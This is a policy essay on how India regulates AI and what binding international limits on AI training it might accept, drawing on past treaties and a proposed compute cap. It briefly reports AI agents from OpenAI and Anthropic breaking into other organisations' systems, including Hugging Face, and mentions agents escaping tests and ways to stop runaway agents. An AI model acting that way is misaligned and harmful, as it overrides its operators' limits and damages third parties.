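The most developed example for AI is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training, a system for sharing training data. Suppose a startup wants to train a model on a hospital's records. As Lexplosion Solutions' *MeitY Introduces Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture (DEPA) For AI Training* (2026) describes the process, the hospital first removes details that identify patients, encrypts the records and labels them with their origin and sensitivity. The startup then states its purpose in a formal request, and an electronic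 contract system checks the request against the hospital's conditions. If the request passes, the startup trains its model in a secure computing environment and never receives the raw records.

The system also uses differential privacy, a method of adding random noise so that a result reveals very little about any one person. The standard definition is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here M is the training procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ by one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one patient changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1.

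Engineers can build this duty into software because it has an exact definition, but no such definition exists for a model that is safe enough to release. The Guidelines acknowledge that DEPA does little to control a model after training and that the privacy methods can make models perform worse.

A data centre could measure training compute automatically, so India's techno-legal approach would suit a limit on the size of training runs better than a rule that requires officials to judge how dangerous a model is. The committee, however, had other uses in mind, such as proving where an image came from.

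### Deepfakes and the three-hour deadline

In February 2026, three months after the Guidelines, the government made binding rules about AI. It amended the rules for online platforms to cover "synthetically generated information", meaning realistic audio, pictures and video made or altered by computer. The amendments took effect on 20 February, during the AI Impact Summit, where the government was promoting voluntary commitments.

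Services that create synthetic content must label it clearly and, where technically feasible, attach permanent data that identifies its source. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer. The rules exempt routine editing, such as colour correction. An October 2025 draft would have required labels to cover at least 10 percent of an image, but the ministry dropped that minimum after companies objected.

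The rules also cut the time for removing unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. For intimate images posted without consent, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. A platform that fails to comply can lose its protection from liability.

India's government wrote these rules, so it does not distrust all limits on technology. It seems to prefer dealing first with harms that people already suffer. But the rules also increase the state's power over what people can say online. With only three hours to comply, a company has little time to check whether an order is lawful and will be tempted to remove anything an official complains about. The Gemini dispute suggests that protecting politicians was part of the motive in 2024, and it may have been in 2026 too. Whatever the motive, the rules control what people publish with AI but do not limit what developers may train.

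India also does not object to a rule merely because foreigners wrote it. The Guidelines use the OECD's definition of an AI incident, although India does not belong to the OECD. They also cite C2PA, an industry standard for tracing content, which American companies helped create, and propose an international committee to develop global standards for content authentication. India can adopt these standards when it likes and change its mind later, which would be harder under a treaty.

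### The turn towards a law

In December 2025 S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said no dedicated AI law was planned, according to a Hindustan Times report published when the policy changed. The change began on 17 September 2026, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, when Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said that "regulation always plays a role in every new technology". He said regulation was mainly about user safety, which he considered a very large problem in AI. Nuclear technology was "very physical", he said, so "the imagination of how to be safe is much easier" (NDTV's *AI Brings Benefits But Also Risks, Regulation Has A Role, Says Minister* (2026)).

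The contrast holds for model weights but not for chips, which are as physical as reactors. His emphasis on user safety also leaves out the incidents that had caused the alarm. Hugging Face was not using the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems, so a law that protected only the users of an AI product would not have covered that attack.

Four days later, ministry sources, who saw no reason to pause Indian research, said they were tightening incident-reporting rules. They told Business Standard that companies already had to report cyber incidents of this kind, and that the changes would affect the "norms, timeframe and content" of the reports.

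The existing duty comes from strict directions that CERT-In, the government's cyber emergency team, issued in April 2022. Companies must report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. The directions also require data centres, cloud companies and virtual private network (VPN) providers to keep customer records for five years. Several foreign VPN companies removed their servers from India in protest, but the government kept the requirement.

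Still, the 2022 directions were written with attacks on computers in mind. It is unclear whether a developer would have to report an agent that escaped from a test and harmed nobody, although a safety regulator would want that kind of early warning. The Guidelines propose a separate national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report in confidence and without fear of penalties. That should produce more reports of near misses, but a company could still choose not to report an embarrassing incident.

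On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI rules within a month. He said deepfakes would be a major focus and called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" (The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026)). He also wanted a "techno-legal solution" and more responsibility for industry, according to Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026).

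By 23 October he was saying that AI's risks called for a law. Hindustan Times reported that he contrasted governments that let a technology develop before regulating it with what he called the European habit of trying to "swat" each innovation early, and that he said India's bias had always been towards innovation. NDTV Profit's *AI Law In The Works?* (2026) noted that he did not say whether India would pass a separate law or amend existing ones.

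He had also asked for some way of stopping AI systems that go out of control. In NDTV's *AI Consultation Paper* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, explained that to stop an agent, its operator would have to block its new requests to other software, revoke its access and cancel the jobs it had already started. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Padmanabhuni would base the rules on what a system can do, such as move money, and not on whether its maker calls it an agent. Such a rule could also cover foreign systems that Indian companies use, but it would not cover an agent run from abroad by someone with no business in India.

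Officials were more cautious about regulating AI than their minister. One told Hindustan Times (*As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*) that "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone", and wanted stricter rules only in critical sectors. Some regulators had already acted. On 30 October the telecom regulator published draft guidelines that would make phone companies report serious AI failures and take responsibility for AI they buy. The securities regulator has told investment advisers to disclose how much they use AI in making decisions for clients.

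Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about whether this was enough. NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that India needed a robust law soon because rules for platforms do not cover everyone who uses AI. Kazim Rizvi of The Dialogue, a think tank, thought India was right to take its time, since sectoral regulators could act on the risks they saw and their experience would inform any later law. Sectoral rules are faster, but no sectoral regulator is responsible for a general model that nobody has yet used in banking or telecoms.

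Vaishnaw's one-month deadline passed on 8 November. In late November the paper was still inside the ministry, and the government had not introduced a bill.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

The sequence of events suggests that India acts on harms it can already see. The Guidelines call for a risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm", and the government has largely followed this approach. It wrote rules on deepfakes after they had become common in fraud and harassment, and began discussing a law after AI agents had broken into real organisations.

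This is somewhat encouraging for other governments, since India changed its position within a year when the evidence changed. But waiting for clear evidence works poorly for catastrophic risks, where the first such evidence might be the catastrophe. Supporters of early limits would have to persuade India to treat smaller incidents as warnings, as it seems to have done in September.

India's lack of rules for frontier developers is weaker evidence of its attitude to limits. It has no frontier developer, so for now such rules would apply only to foreign companies, and the 2024 advisory showed that officials were willing to regulate foreign companies. A better test will come when an Indian company trains a model large enough for a limit to affect it.

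### Staff, laboratories and legal powers

If India accepted an international limit on training, it would need to find large training runs on its territory, measure them and stop the ones that broke the rules. It already has some of the means to do this.

| Task | What India has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Know who rents large clusters | Customer records that cloud companies and data centres must keep for five years | Records for companies that train on their own chips |
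| Measure training runs | GPU hours that the government approves for each project in the IndiaAI Mission | Reports from private data centres |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | The IndiaAI Safety Institute and its university partners | Money, specialists and a right to demand access |
| Stop a training run or a release | Powers over online content and cyber incidents | A clear power over models |

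The Safety Institute is the weakest part. Vaishnaw announced it in January 2025 as a network of universities and research institutes. Krishnan writes in the Guidelines that the IndiaAI Mission has already set it up, yet a year later officials told NDTV that an AI safety institute was "being considered". They may have meant a larger institution than the network, but the confusion suggests that the existing one has little presence inside the government.

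When the government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, it allotted Rs 20.46 crore (about $2.5 million) over five years to safety, or 0.2 percent of the programme's budget. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about £66 million a year, spends more than that in two weeks. The British institute has also tested leading American models before their release, with the developers' cooperation. No Indian law obliges a foreign company to hand over a model for testing, and India's trade agreement with Britain limits what it can demand from British software firms.

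The Guidelines say that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to buy AI systems, manage the risks or oversee their use, and they recommend training. India has many engineers who could do this work, but the government would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more.

Legal powers would be easier to create. Article 253 of the constitution lets parliament pass any law to carry out a treaty, even on subjects that normally belong to the states. Parliament used this kind of power for the Chemical Weapons Convention, passing an act in 2000 that set up a national authority and gave inspectors the right to enter private factories. India had ratified the convention four years earlier, and the act did not come into force until 2005. International inspectors were already working in India by then, so the delay did not stop India from complying. But the government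 had declared its own stockpile and could open those sites itself, whereas private companies own most of the chips an AI agreement would cover.

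## What binding limits might India accept?

India's parliament could pass a law to carry out an AI treaty, but the government does not appear to have stated its conditions for accepting binding limits on AI, so they have to be inferred. The best evidence is which treaties India has joined or refused and how it has voted on autonomous weapons, a subject on which governments are already discussing an instrument that could become binding.

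### The chemical weapons ban

India signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, the day after it opened for signature. Members must declare any chemical weapons they have, destroy all of them and let inspectors into their chemical industry. The requirement to destroy all weapons applied equally to Russia, which had about 40,000 tonnes, and the United States, which had about 28,000.

In June 1997 India declared 1,044 tonnes of sulphur mustard, a blistering agent. The declaration was embarrassing because in 1992 India had promised Pakistan never to develop, produce or acquire chemical weapons. India destroyed the last of the stockpile in March 2009, within a deadline that the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had extended by two years. Russia finished destroying its own stockpile in 2017, and the United States did so in 2023.

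Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover private companies as well as arsenals. For many common industrial chemicals that could also be used in weapons, inspectors can visit only plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year, which excludes most small firms. A country under inspection may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. Any member can also demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, though none did in the convention's first 25 years. The council that oversees the convention reserves some seats for countries with large chemical industries, and India has sat on it from the start.

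An AI treaty could copy much of this. A threshold for computing power would spare small developers, just as the 200-tonne rule spares small chemical plants. Inspectors could measure how much computing a data centre does without seeing customers' data or a model's weights.

But India had reasons to join besides fairness. From 2000, members could no longer trade certain chemicals with non-members, so staying out would have hurt Indian exporters. The inspections are also somewhat unequal in practice. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. India stayed in the convention anyway, so it can evidently tolerate some unequal treatment under rules that are equal on paper.

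### The ozone treaty

India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol when other governments agreed on it in September 1987. The protocol required members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and aerosols. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait an extra ten years. India used far less than that but still refused to join, arguing that the industrial countries had caused almost all the damage and that their companies owned the technology for making substitutes.

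The industrial countries needed India to join because hundreds of millions of new refrigerators in India and China could have cancelled out much of their reductions. In London in June 1990, the members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. The members also promised to transfer substitutes and related technology on fair terms. If a developing country could not comply because the money or technology had not arrived, it could notify the others, who then had to consider its case before acting against it.

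India joined the Montreal Protocol in June 1992. It had until 2010 to stop using CFCs, 14 years longer than the industrial countries, and it ended production early, in August 2008. The protocol's promise of technology worked less well than its fund, because private companies owned the substitutes and governments could not force the companies to sell. One supplier reportedly asked an Indian firm for $25 million for a leading process, and the firm developed its own. A promise of AI access would have the same weakness, since companies own the best models and chips.

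In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol extended it to another group of gases, hydrofluorocarbons, and gave India easier terms than China. China had to freeze its use of them in 2024, while India has until 2028. India ratified the amendment in 2021.

The ozone treaty shows that India accepts unequal limits when they favour it. India got its terms by staying out until other countries needed it to join. This tactic works only for a country whose absence could undermine the agreement.

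### The votes on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018.

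Since 2023 Austria and other countries have also put resolutions on the subject to the UN General Assembly. These are not binding, but India's votes on them show how its position has changed. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against |
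| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | For |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Neither against nor abstaining |

The 2023 resolution mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. India voted against it along with Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia complained that the text undermined the CCW's expert group. The United States also wanted the CCW to remain the main forum but voted for the resolution, so concern about the forum doesn't by itself explain voting against it.

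India softened its position in 2024, even though that year's UN resolution on autonomous weapons went further. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists India among the abstainers and reports that the resolution created a new UN forum on the weapons.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons moved towards India's position. It did not order another round of talks outside the CCW, and it asked CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign group was disappointed that the resolution did not launch treaty negotiations. India voted in favour and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), India's Permanent Mission to the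 UN still called the CCW the right forum. It wanted a balance between "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives", and noted that the expert group was working by consensus without deciding in advance what kind of instrument would result.

The United States supported the resolution in 2023 and opposed it in December 2025, while India moved in the opposite direction, so India was not simply following Washington. China abstained both times, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

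The First Committee approved another resolution in October 2026 with 163 states in favour, though that total does not show how India voted. The more important decision came in November, when a CCW review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. Opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the outcome, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

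Because the conference decided by consensus, India must at least have chosen not to block the decision. The decision leaves a binding rule possible but doesn't commit India to one. The talks are about how armies use AI, so a country could accept a rule that a person must control every attack while refusing any limit on the models it trains.

India's position on landmines suggests what it would want in a weapons protocol. It accepted CCW rules that let it keep mines as long as they are detectable, and it has stopped exporting them, but it has refused the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines completely. In explaining its 2025 votes, India said that affordable technology able to fill the mines' "legitimate defensive role" would make abolition much easier, and it mentioned the needs of states with long borders. In 1999 India also agreed to an advance ban, the CCW protocol on blinding lasers,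 which governments had written before any army was known to have used such weapons in combat.

### Candidate conditions and the evidence for them

The table compares several treaties on points India might care about. The "China" entries show whether China was a member when India joined or, for treaties India has refused, whether China is a member now.

| Treaty | Same rules for all? | Did India help write it? | China | India |
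|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | No | Outside | Joined in 1963 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Yes, from American and Soviet drafts | Outside until 1984 | Joined in 1974 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Signed but had not ratified | Joined in 1996 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No, easier for developing countries | It negotiated the 1990 changes | Member | Joined in 1992 |
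| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Yes | Not as a full participant | Outside | Refused |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Mostly, though India thinks it favours exporters | Yes | Member since 2020 | Refused |

India seems unwilling to give up a capability it considers important while a rival keeps it. This condition fits its record better than equal obligations, which it has demanded since 1965. India refused the mine ban, which treats every member alike, but accepted the Montreal Protocol and the 2008 nuclear exception, which do not. On AI, the condition would rule out a treaty that let American and Chinese companies continue training above a level forbidden to Indian ones, but not a treaty that gave India easier terms than the leading countries.

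Helping to draft a treaty seems less essential to India than its speeches imply. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wrote the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and India signed it within days. But India had been asking for an end to testing since 1954, so the treaty gave it part of what it wanted. The treaty also left underground tests legal, and India's 1974 test was underground. The Osaka Track is the opposite case, where India was offered a role in the drafting and turned it down.

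India seems to place more value on a forum where nobody can outvote it. It has defended consensus in the CCW and at the WTO, and it used the consensus rule in Geneva to block the test ban in 1996. A consensus rule would be a serious problem for an AI agreement, because the United States, China and Russia would also have vetoes and could water down the text. Waslekar and colleagues say that countries which invest early in AI safety institutions will write the rules. On that view, India needs more testing capacity to make good use of a seat, whatever the voting procedure.

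The case for guaranteed access or finance comes mostly from the ozone treaty and the fuel assurances of 2006. India's abstention on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 is another example. India's delegate said that exporting countries must not be able to use the treaty to cut off importers without consequences. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said something very similar about AI models in 2026.

Indian civil society groups want broader guarantees. In *AI Governance from the South*, a summary of a discussion held alongside the New Delhi summit, Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026) called for "equitable and non-discriminatory access" to computing power, large datasets and skilled people, and for regulators to remove barriers created by cost and past accumulation of data. They also think the emphasis on AI safety limits governance to technical and often speculative risks. They do not speak for the government,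 but an agreement that only imposed limits would be hard to defend to groups like theirs.

However, India joined the bans on chemical and biological weapons without any fund, probably because those bans did very little harm to its economy, whereas giving up cheap refrigerants would have slowed development. A ceiling on AI training far above what Indian companies can reach would also do little harm at first. India would probably still ask for chips or computing time, because it has done so in every other AI forum, but it might sign for less.

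India has good reasons to insist that China accept the same terms. China's bomb was central to India's refusal to join the NPT. In November 2026 India and Israel cast the only two votes against a resolution sponsored by Pakistan and Belarus on controlling conventional arms region by region. The Indian delegate said that security concerns extend beyond narrowly defined regions "for well-known reasons", according to Mint's *Why did India and Israel oppose Pakistan-backed arms control resolution at UN?* He did not name China, but China is the obvious reason a balance between India and Pakistan alone would not satisfy India.

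Yet India joined three of the treaties in the table before China did. China denounced the 1963 test ban and never signed it. India gave up nothing in those cases that it thought it needed against China. Frontier AI could be different, since Indian leaders have begun to describe models as tools for attacking and defending banks, hospitals and power grids. This suggests that India could agree to a high limit before China does, but would be unlikely to accept one that constrained its own developers unless China were bound too.

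A military exemption is probably close to essential for India to accept binding limits. India wants weapons rules to allow for military necessity, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) lists it among the countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons. India accepts that the laws of war apply, but when it voted for a resolution on military AI in 2025, it said it "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law in armed conflicts" (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanations of Vote*, 2025).

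India accepted the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which have no military exemption, so it can do without one when it does not want the capability. But a military exemption from a limit on AI training might hurt India. The American and Chinese armed forces could use it to train enormous models in secret, while India's could not afford to. The exemption would formally apply to every country equally but would mostly benefit the countries that lead in AI. India might do better with an agreement that exempts how armies use models but not how large those models are.

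There is weaker evidence that India wants its companies exempt from inspections. Startups forced the IT ministry to back down on requiring permission for AI models in 2024, and India chose which reactors to open to inspectors under the nuclear deal. But foreign inspectors have visited private Indian factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than two decades. Indian companies could probably accept similar inspections of the largest data centres if American and Chinese sites faced them too. They would object far more to handing over source code or model weights. India has promised Britain not to demand source code from British companies, and it would expect the same protection for its own.

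### Waslekar's "inverse" NPT

The most specific Indian proposal for a binding limit comes from outside the government. Waslekar, in *India's AI Gambit*, an essay from mid-2025 that shares its title with the later NatStrat report, wanted India to rally the Global South behind an "AI of Humanity Agreement". It has three parts:

- A worldwide cap of 10^28 operations for training a model and 10^21 for inference (running a model after training), with expert validation and audits. The cap would last ten years at first, with reviews every five.
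- A Global AI Accelerator, or GAIA, an international laboratory for research on science, health and climate.
- Regional centres in India, Brazil and South Africa to train people from developing countries.

He called this an inverse NPT because his cap would hold back only a few very ambitious companies, mostly in the United States and China, and leave everyone else free to catch up.

The cap was 100,000 times what Indian language models used, by his account, which puts those models at about 10^23 operations. That was plausible in 2025, but the gap has already narrowed. For Sarvam's largest model, the ratio in late 2026 is

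10^28 ÷ (7.4 × 10^23) ≈ 13,500

If all 45,000 GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission were H100s running together at 40 percent of peak speed, India would still need almost 18 years to reach the cap of 10^28 operations in a training run. Waslekar was therefore right that money, energy, hardware and talent would limit India long before the cap did.

The American leaders are much closer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out that July. The cap is 20 times higher. If the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, as Epoch's data suggested, somebody reaches it after

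log₅(20) ≈ 1.9 years

or around May 2027. At threefold growth it would take 2.7 years. On the faster trend, the largest run in late 2026 would already be a little under half the cap, though companies publish so little about training that nobody outside can be sure.

At the same growth rate, Sarvam would reach the cap in early 2032, about six years after its present model. That rate is optimistic for a company with so few chips, but if Sarvam achieved it, a ten-year cap could constrain India before it expired. A five-year review would come at about the right time for India to ask for a change, though by then the leaders might prefer to keep the cap where it was.

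The inference cap has no stated unit, and the choice of unit changes everything:

- If 10^21 is the limit for answering one request, Sarvam's model could process about 50 billion tokens per answer, so the cap would restrict almost nobody.
- If it is the limit per second for one company or data centre, it equals about a million H100s at full speed, which might restrict the very largest operators.
- If it is the total for a model's lifetime, Sarvam would have to switch its model off after 50 billion tokens. A million people using 1,000 tokens a day would get there in 50 days.

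Only the second reading makes sense as a limit on the leaders, and a treaty would have to spell it out.

### Why the cap has to come first

A cap that nobody has crossed would avoid the central fault India found in the NPT, because no company would have a model that others could not lawfully build. The leading companies would keep their better data and methods, but the treaty would not give them a legal advantage as well.

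India has joined a treaty of this kind before. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids members to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and no country already had any there to keep. India signed it around the time it was rejecting the NPT.

If the leaders cross 10^28 first, governments will have to decide what to do about models above it. They could order companies to withdraw them, but inspectors could hardly verify that. Letting companies keep them would divide countries by date, as the NPT does. Governments could also raise the cap, but at fivefold annual growth each tenfold increase would last only about 17 months, so negotiators could end up having to raise it again and again.

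The proposal's main weakness is timing. After a decade of talks, the expert group on autonomous weapons has two years just to write a text. Diplomats finished the Montreal Protocol in less than a year of formal negotiation, but they already had a framework treaty and only had to deal with a few manufacturers. Even at that pace, an AI cap that governments began negotiating in late 2026 would probably come too late to be set at 10^28.

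Starting with a higher cap would treat everybody equally but do little for safety in the near term. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were very probably trained below 10^28, so Waslekar's cap would have permitted all of them. The cap would also become looser as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result halves every year, then by its tenth year a cap of 10^28 allows what would have taken about 10^31 at the start. A cap low enough to prevent dangerous models today would catch existing ones and raise the question of who may keep them.

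Waslekar's shared laboratory would help India more directly than the cap. To train one model a year at the limit, it would need about 800,000 H100s and more than a gigawatt of power. He would pattern it on ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. India is one of ITER's seven members and is paying about 9 percent of the construction cost, mostly in equipment, so it is willing to contribute to a shared project of this size. But the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034. An AI laboratory that took half as long to build would be obsolete before it opened, though its members could avoid the delay by renting existing data centres.

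The politics have become harder since Waslekar wrote. He thought Washington and Beijing might be receptive because neither wants to cede too much control to a few corporations. But in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios rejected global AI governance, which counts against this in Washington's case. Waslekar also wanted a core group of Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to support India. South Africa did not endorse the New Delhi Declaration, which would have required far less of it than joining this group would, and the two Gulf states depend on American chips for their AI plans.

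### Terms settled by Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. China calls the talks simply an AI dialogue. The two governments planned their next exchange for November. Neither has proposed a limit on training, but a limit would have to begin with them, because companies in the two countries build almost all of the most powerful models.

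India is not part of the dialogue and is not known to have officially objected to it. When Jaishankar called that month for the Global South to have a larger role, he was talking about AI governance in general. Waslekar had warned a year earlier that the two powers were "quietly negotiating norms and rules" while India stood aside. The nuclear precedent gives Indians some reason to worry, since the main drafts of the NPT came from the United States and the Soviet Union.

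India's main concern with an AI agreement between the United States and China is whom it would bind. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed several treaties limiting their own missiles, and India objected only that the cuts were too small. An AI agreement that restrained only American and Chinese companies would give India time to catch up without requiring its signature or restricting Indian developers.

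The United States and China could also agree to restrain everyone else. The Soviet Union joined the United States among the founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s because neither wanted more nuclear states. Washington and Beijing could similarly decide to keep powerful models from terrorists and unstable governments by ending the publication of weights and rationing chips. India would lose hosted American models and open Chinese ones at the same time. It would have much less room to play one supplier against the other, so this outcome would probably revive the "nuclear apartheid" argument faster than any other.

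India would have some bargaining power against such an arrangement, because it could become a place to evade a cap. A one-gigawatt data centre like those Reliance plans at Jamnagar could hold about 700,000 H100s, enough to train a model with 10^28 operations in roughly 14 months. If India stayed outside the agreement, a foreign company could rent the site for training that the cap prohibited at home. The two powers would then need India's signature, much as the industrial countries did in 1990. But Jamnagar's chips will be mostly American, so the United States could refuse to supply them until India agreed, whereas no other country could shut down India's CFC factories.
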